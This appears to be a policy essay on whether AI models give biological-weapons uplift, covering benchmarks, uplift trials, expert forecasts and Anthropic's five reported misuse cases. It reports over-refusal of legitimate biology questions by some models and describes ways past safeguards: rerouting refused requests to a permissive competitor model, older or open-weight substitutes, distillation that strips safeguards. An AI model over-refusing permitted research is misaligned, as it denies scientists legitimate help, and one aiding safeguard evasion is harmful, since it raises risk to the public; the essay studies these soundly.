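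| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Troubleshooting published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four thresholds by the upper bound, which adjusts for refusals, and two without that adjustment. OpenAI treated it as High. The adjustment made the difference on the test OpenAI designed specifically for tacit knowledge, so that result mostly shows that the model refused many questions. The model also fell short on troubleshooting published protocols, which a beginner working alone would probably need to do.

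None of this makes the High rating unreasonable. OpenAI calls it a precaution and says that wet-lab studies could change its conclusion. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI doesn't claim in its documents that models can guide a novice to a weapon, though people sometimes cite these ratings as proof that they can.

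### Answering questions is not doing experiments

Even people who use the VCT acknowledge its limits. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a test of relevant knowledge rather than "end-to-end biological misuse capability". In the Active Site trial, participants with access to o3 and other models of the same generation were no more likely than the internet-only group to complete the core laboratory tasks, even though those models were already outscoring most virologists on the VCT.

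One likely reason is that in every VCT question, a virologist has already noticed the problem and picked out the details that matter. A novice at the bench has to do this unaided before a model can help. SecureBio anticipated this objection and replied that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems where virologists think people are most likely to fail without guidance.

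That reply was reasonable in April 2025, but it fits poorly with Active Site's later trial results. Until someone repeats that trial with current models, the claim that novices now get expert-level help in the laboratory is an extrapolation from written tests.

Developers are also testing models that do more of the work themselves. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra worked unaided through simulated laboratory procedures on harmless organisms. If models could run real automated equipment unaided, a novice's lack of manual skill would matter less. But it is much easier to succeed in a simulation than in a laboratory, where equipment breaks and samples get contaminated.

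### Help for people who are already trained

Some specialists think the greater danger is that models will help people who already know how to work in a laboratory, and that the argument about novices misses this. These people can spot a model's mistakes, know what to ask and need help with only a few steps.

If a model doubled everyone's chance of success, a trained virologist who started at 10% would gain ten percentage points, while a novice who started at 0.1% would gain a tenth of a point. A hundred such novices would add as much risk as one such virologist. These numbers are invented, and there are far more than a hundred novices for every virologist, so the comparison depends heavily on how many people in each group want to cause harm. But it shows why a study that finds little uplift for novices, like Active Site's, is only partly reassuring.

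There is little direct evidence on whether models help experts. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, its scientists say the model gave "meaningful expert uplift" on dual-use tasks in mid-2026, although its limited judgement meant it still needed human input. Three of SecureBio's scientists had earlier spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5. Given the samples and aim of one research project, it proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished follow-up study the project's researchers had already carried out. These are informed opinions, but SecureBio did not compare experts using the models with experts working without them. OpenAI's 2024 trial did make that comparison, but it tested GPT-4 and included only written tasks.

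GPT-6 Astra's results on OpenAI's tests for the Critical threshold are evidence against this view. The tests cover biological design, such as predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, and the model fell short on all four current ones. OpenAI set the pass marks partly by surveying 14 outside experts and calls the marks preliminary. The High threshold concerns novices and known threats, while Critical mainly concerns experts and new threats. Neither clearly covers a model that helps an expert produce a known threat faster, though this may be the easiest kind of help for a model to give.

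*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted five possible instances of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses, work that can also have legitimate aims. Anthropic did not take the cases as evidence of an imminent threat, but it linked them to "state actors of concern" who routinely get around its access controls. Such users are very different from the untrained people working alone in most novice trials.

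Many specialists still worry more about less-skilled actors. Bettelheim and Owens also describe a September 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, in which 70% of more than 100 national security experts said AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The respondents saw lower barriers for less-skilled actors and states as the chief threat.

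What a safeguard has to do depends on whether novices or experienced people are the greater concern. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 tended to discuss dangerous topics in general terms while withholding practical detail. It judged that this probably limits how much uplift novices get, but that experienced people could still benefit from help choosing a research direction, identifying bottlenecks and using biological design software.

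## Whether filtering removes the help that matters

None of these trials measured how much of a model's help a filter removes, so the most direct evidence is what specialists expect. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also asked how the risk would change if models reached certain abilities, and if governments and developers then took precautions.

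| Scenario | Median expert's yearly risk | Roughly one epidemic every |
|---|---|---|
| No added assumption | 0.3% | 330 years |
| Models match a top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% | 70 years |
| Models let half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% | 80 years |
| The same, with both precautions below | 0.4% | 250 years |

The first precaution was that developers would keep frontier models closed, by not releasing their parameters, and add safeguards against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions. The second was that major economies would require synthesis screening, in which DNA and RNA makers check their customers and orders.

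The influenza scenario adds 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk, and the precautions remove 0.85 points, or about nine tenths of the increase. The experts' estimate of the risk also fell close to the baseline when they assumed that models had helped only a tenth of non-experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 27 of the 46 experts knew both biosecurity and wet-lab research.

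This result combines filters with screening, so it doesn't show that filters work, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that they do. Suppose screening removes 80% of the added risk and model safeguards remove half of what is left. Together they remove 90%, and the total would be the same if the two figures were swapped. An expert who thinks filters remove most of the added risk and one who thinks they remove little could therefore both have answered 0.4%. The scenario also assumes that every frontier model is closed, so an attacker has no equally good open-weight model to use.

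Most participants also underestimated model abilities. They thought models would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but o3 had already done so by April 2025. If the 1.5% forecast was right, the risk should have risen fivefold. Yet the later panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed still gave a median of 0.3% before it knew the result of the Active Site trial. These were different people answering a slightly different question, but the 2025 experts seem to have overestimated how much a test score would change their minds.

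### Filters as one layer among several

Many specialists think filters are worth having but not enough on their own. In August 2026, RAND published a report with nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the measures would restrict dangerous information, make materials harder to get, detect signs of misuse and deter people from trying. RAND counts public health preparedness as a deterrent, since an attack is less attractive if the target can contain it.

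Steph Guerra, the lead author, told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", but that the range of possible attackers calls for several measures that reinforce each other. She also wants tiered access to the biological data most open to misuse, which would let legitimate scientists use it but not the general public. Much of drug companies' data is already private, and she is more concerned about open tools and data, many of which come from universities.

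Other groups have reached similar conclusions. In *An update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense asks the United States to invest in both model safeguards and synthesis screening. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) include filters for specialised biological design tools among several layers of protection.

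One reason to layer safeguards is that two can stop more attackers than one. If a filter and screening would each stop half of all attackers on their own, only a quarter would get through both, assuming the two measures fail independently. But a well-funded group with trained staff is more likely than a novice to get past both, so layers probably reduce the risk from novices by more than the risk from experts.

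"One layer among several" is also easy to agree with, because it doesn't commit anyone to a view of how much the filter contributes. The size of that contribution matters once a filter has drawbacks or a government has to choose which layer to require by law.

### Checks on materials

Some specialists would put more weight on the point where an attacker needs physical material. Luca Righetti and James Black, who both worked on the 2025 survey, argue this with Kamile Lukosiute in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a 2026 analysis for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Their main concern is specialised biological models, which learn from data such as genetic sequences. They argue that AI coding agents are making it easier for people with little expertise to modify these models and undo their safeguards, or to build new models.

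If so, any safeguard that depends on the work being difficult will get weaker as the agents improve. Righetti and colleagues therefore suggest that mandatory synthesis screening and tighter control of dangerous pathogen data may hold up better than refusals or training-data filtering. They also want oversight of cloud laboratories. But they say a layered defence with all of these measures, including filters, will still be necessary. They differ from Guerra mostly in emphasis.

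Unlike a filter, a check on materials applies no matter which model the attacker used, or whether they used one at all. A filter on Claude does nothing about a plan made with another company's model, but that plan may require an order from the same DNA supplier as a plan made with Claude.

Screening gene synthesis orders helps only if the screening is in place and works. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes current list-based screening as uneven and calls for a standardised system. Pannu's request that Congress regulate gene synthesis addresses the same problem. Screening also does little about people who already have the organism, as some research laboratories do.

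### The cost to legitimate research

*AIが生物兵器を生む日*, the Japanese edition of a September 2026 MIT Technology Review article by Jessica Hamzelou, reports that quite a few scientists hold a third view, that existing measures are sufficient. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doesn't quite share this view, but she also puts established controls first, preferring export controls and treaty inspections.

A related complaint is that filters mostly get in the way of legitimate research, and there is some evidence for it. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) asked four models legitimate biology questions. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none.

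A refusal rate of a third seriously hinders a working biologist. But a model that answers everything would have a refusal rate of zero, so the models with no refusals weren't necessarily better designed. To find out whether refusals depend on risk, a tester has to compare harmless and risky questions on the same topic. When Mahato did this, a Claude Opus model refused the risky questions 55 percentage points more often than the harmless ones, so its refusals depended on the risk and not just on the topic.

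But the model still stopped too many harmless questions. On 104 new pairs of questions, Mahato tested two set-ups that combined the model's own refusals with an added filter, and set a limit of 20% on interference with the harmless ones. Both failed, and allowing for sampling error, the true rate could have been as high as 52% in one and 41% in the other. In the two set-ups that had passed an earlier test, the added filters narrowed the gap between risky and harmless questions by 4.3 points in one and left it unchanged in the other. These were experimental filters, not the ones companies use, so the results are weak evidence of how a well-made commercial filter would perform.

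Mahato also tried to check whether edited answers still contained the dangerous information. After 7,200 judgments, none of the automated checkers was reliable enough to tell. This is a problem for anyone who measures a filter by counting refusals, because an answer can have a warning added or a few details removed and still include the part an attacker needs.

Trusted access, which gives verified scientists capabilities withheld from general users, is the usual answer to the complaint that safeguards hinder legitimate research, and companies have begun to use it. Axios reported in August 2026 that Anthropic did not offer protein design and some other biology capabilities for general use in its most capable model. It is difficult to decide who counts as a verified scientist. Small laboratories and researchers in poorer countries may have more trouble proving their credentials, while a malicious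 scientist at a respected institution may easily pass the checks.

### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed account so far of how filters perform against real users. It details the five suspected misuse cases that Bettelheim and Owens reported. Anthropic banned the users' accounts but did not claim that the scientists involved meant harm.

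| Case | Subject | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enhancing a mosquito-borne virus | The filter blocked the requests, and the users' platform turned to another company's model |
| 2 | How bird flu adapts to mammals | The filter kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | How poxviruses evade the immune system | Claude Opus 5 drafted a full grant application in about an hour |
| 4 | A collection of animal venom toxins | The work went largely unblocked |
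| 5 | Redesigning toxins by computer | The work went largely unblocked |

The second case is the best evidence in favour of filters. A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the filters on stronger models blocked this kind of research. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. If so, the filters removed a good deal of uplift without stopping the conversation. But this is Anthropic's own estimate, and nobody compared the researcher's progress with what it would have been without Claude.

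In the first case, Claude's filter blocked every request related to the original grant application, but it is impossible to say how much help this removed. The requests came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists. To spare academic customers from refusals, the platform's developer sent sensitive requests to a competitor's more permissive model. The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic did not say which model this was or whether it answered. The research continued, and the platform's operator was back on Claude within days of the ban.

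In the last three cases, the filter mostly worked as Anthropic had designed it to. It is meant to keep novices from learning how to make known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to stop trained scientists from studying new compounds that might become either medicines or poisons. For such work, Anthropic concluded, "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", because the text of a technical question doesn't show what the person intends. The company therefore wants to offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked, and to keep enough data to spot misuse.

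This is a significant concession from a company that relies heavily on filters, but it is about experts. None of the five cases involved a novice, so they provide almost no evidence on whether the filter stops the people it was built to stop. They are also cases that Anthropic found and chose to publish. In a separate check of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

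### Disagreement over what the cases mean

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the cases do not show a link to any weapons programme. The viruses and other pathogens involved are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself, and the American military also funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. The researchers may have hidden who they were because the work was secret, or because they were in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude and wanted the best tools available. An expert whom Gounder does not name also found the cases compatible with legitimate research.

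Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, is more alarmed. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he says he thinks the cases are the work of state weapons developers, and he wants only trusted researchers to have this kind of access.

Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and its report contains no direct evidence of a weapons programme. But the disagreement supports Anthropic's point about filters. If two specialists can read the same account and disagree about the purpose of the work, a filter given only a few messages can hardly do better. Koblentz said he would want to know about a researcher's publications, institution and funding. A trusted-access scheme would have to check much the same information.

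Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the cases. In a post that Gounder quotes, he wrote, "The bad news is that those efforts were voluntary." No American policy requires developers to test frontier models for serious biological risks. Inglesby told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for major national security risks.

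Inglesby's point applies to the first case. If each company decides for itself how strict to be, users who are refused can switch to whichever good model refuses least. A common minimum standard would make each company's filter more useful, at least against people who can't run their own model.

### Substitutes for a filtered model

Determined users can sometimes bypass filters. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compares the guardrails to "a flimsy wooden fence" in Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'*. Users often don't need to bypass the filters at all. Older models can remain available after a company improves its safeguards, and when a chatbot refused RAND's teams in the 2024 study, the teams went back to searching the internet.

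How much this matters depends on how good the substitute is. If the filtered model is far better than anything else available, an attacker who has to switch loses most of the uplift, as seems to have happened in Anthropic's second case. If a competitor's model or an open-weight one is nearly as good, the filter only delays the attacker by an afternoon. A filter on the leading model therefore becomes less useful as other models catch up, even if it makes no errors.

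Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another, may speed this up. Anthropic says that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba collected more than 151 million exchanges with Claude without permission between May and July 2026. In its own research, Anthropic found that a copied model can help with dangerous biology even when the exchanges contain little on the subject, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. Anthropic has a commercial reason to object to copying by competitors, but its point about safeguards is hard to dispute, since the filter runs on Anthropic's computers and is not part of the copied model.

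Specialised biological models have even fewer restrictions. According to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on this year's *International AI Safety Report*, most of the high-risk tools are open source and only 3% of biological AI tools have any safeguards. Righetti and colleagues cite an estimate that developers ran biosecurity tests on fewer than 2.5% of such models before release. These tools are harder for a novice to use than a chatbot, so for now they are an alternative mainly for people with some training. Coding agents are making them easier to use.

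### Testing a filter directly

The three-group trial would largely settle whether filtering removes the help that matters. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task with no model, 20% with an unfiltered model and 12% with the same model behind a filter. The model's uplift is 10 percentage points, and the filter removes 8 of them, or 80%. Nobody seems to have published such a trial, so these numbers are invented.

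Mahato's July 2026 paper tests models on benchmarks and has no human participants. Mahato uses "uplift" to mean a change in benchmark results under different safeguards, and explicitly makes no claim about reducing biological risk. Anthropic's trials involve people, but they have only two groups, one with just the internet and one that also has Claude.

One obstacle is that a trial would need about 325 people in each group, or nearly 1,000 in all, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between 12% and 20%. Active Site recruited 153. A written planning trial of that size is feasible, and Gupta and colleagues have already run one with more than 500 people. But putting 1,000 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks would be extremely expensive.

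Choosing the task is harder. Laboratory trials use harmless organisms for safety, but a well-aimed filter should not block questions about them. A trial like Active Site's could therefore find that the filter removes no uplift simply because the task never triggered it. Researchers could adjust the filter to treat the harmless task as dangerous. They would then be testing a stand-in for the real filter, and would have to show separately that the real one recognises dangerous requests just as well.

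Participants given the filtered model should also be free to use anything else an attacker could find, including open-weight models. Otherwise the trial would measure how well the filter blocks one model's answers, and would overstate how much help the filter takes away from someone who can use other sources.
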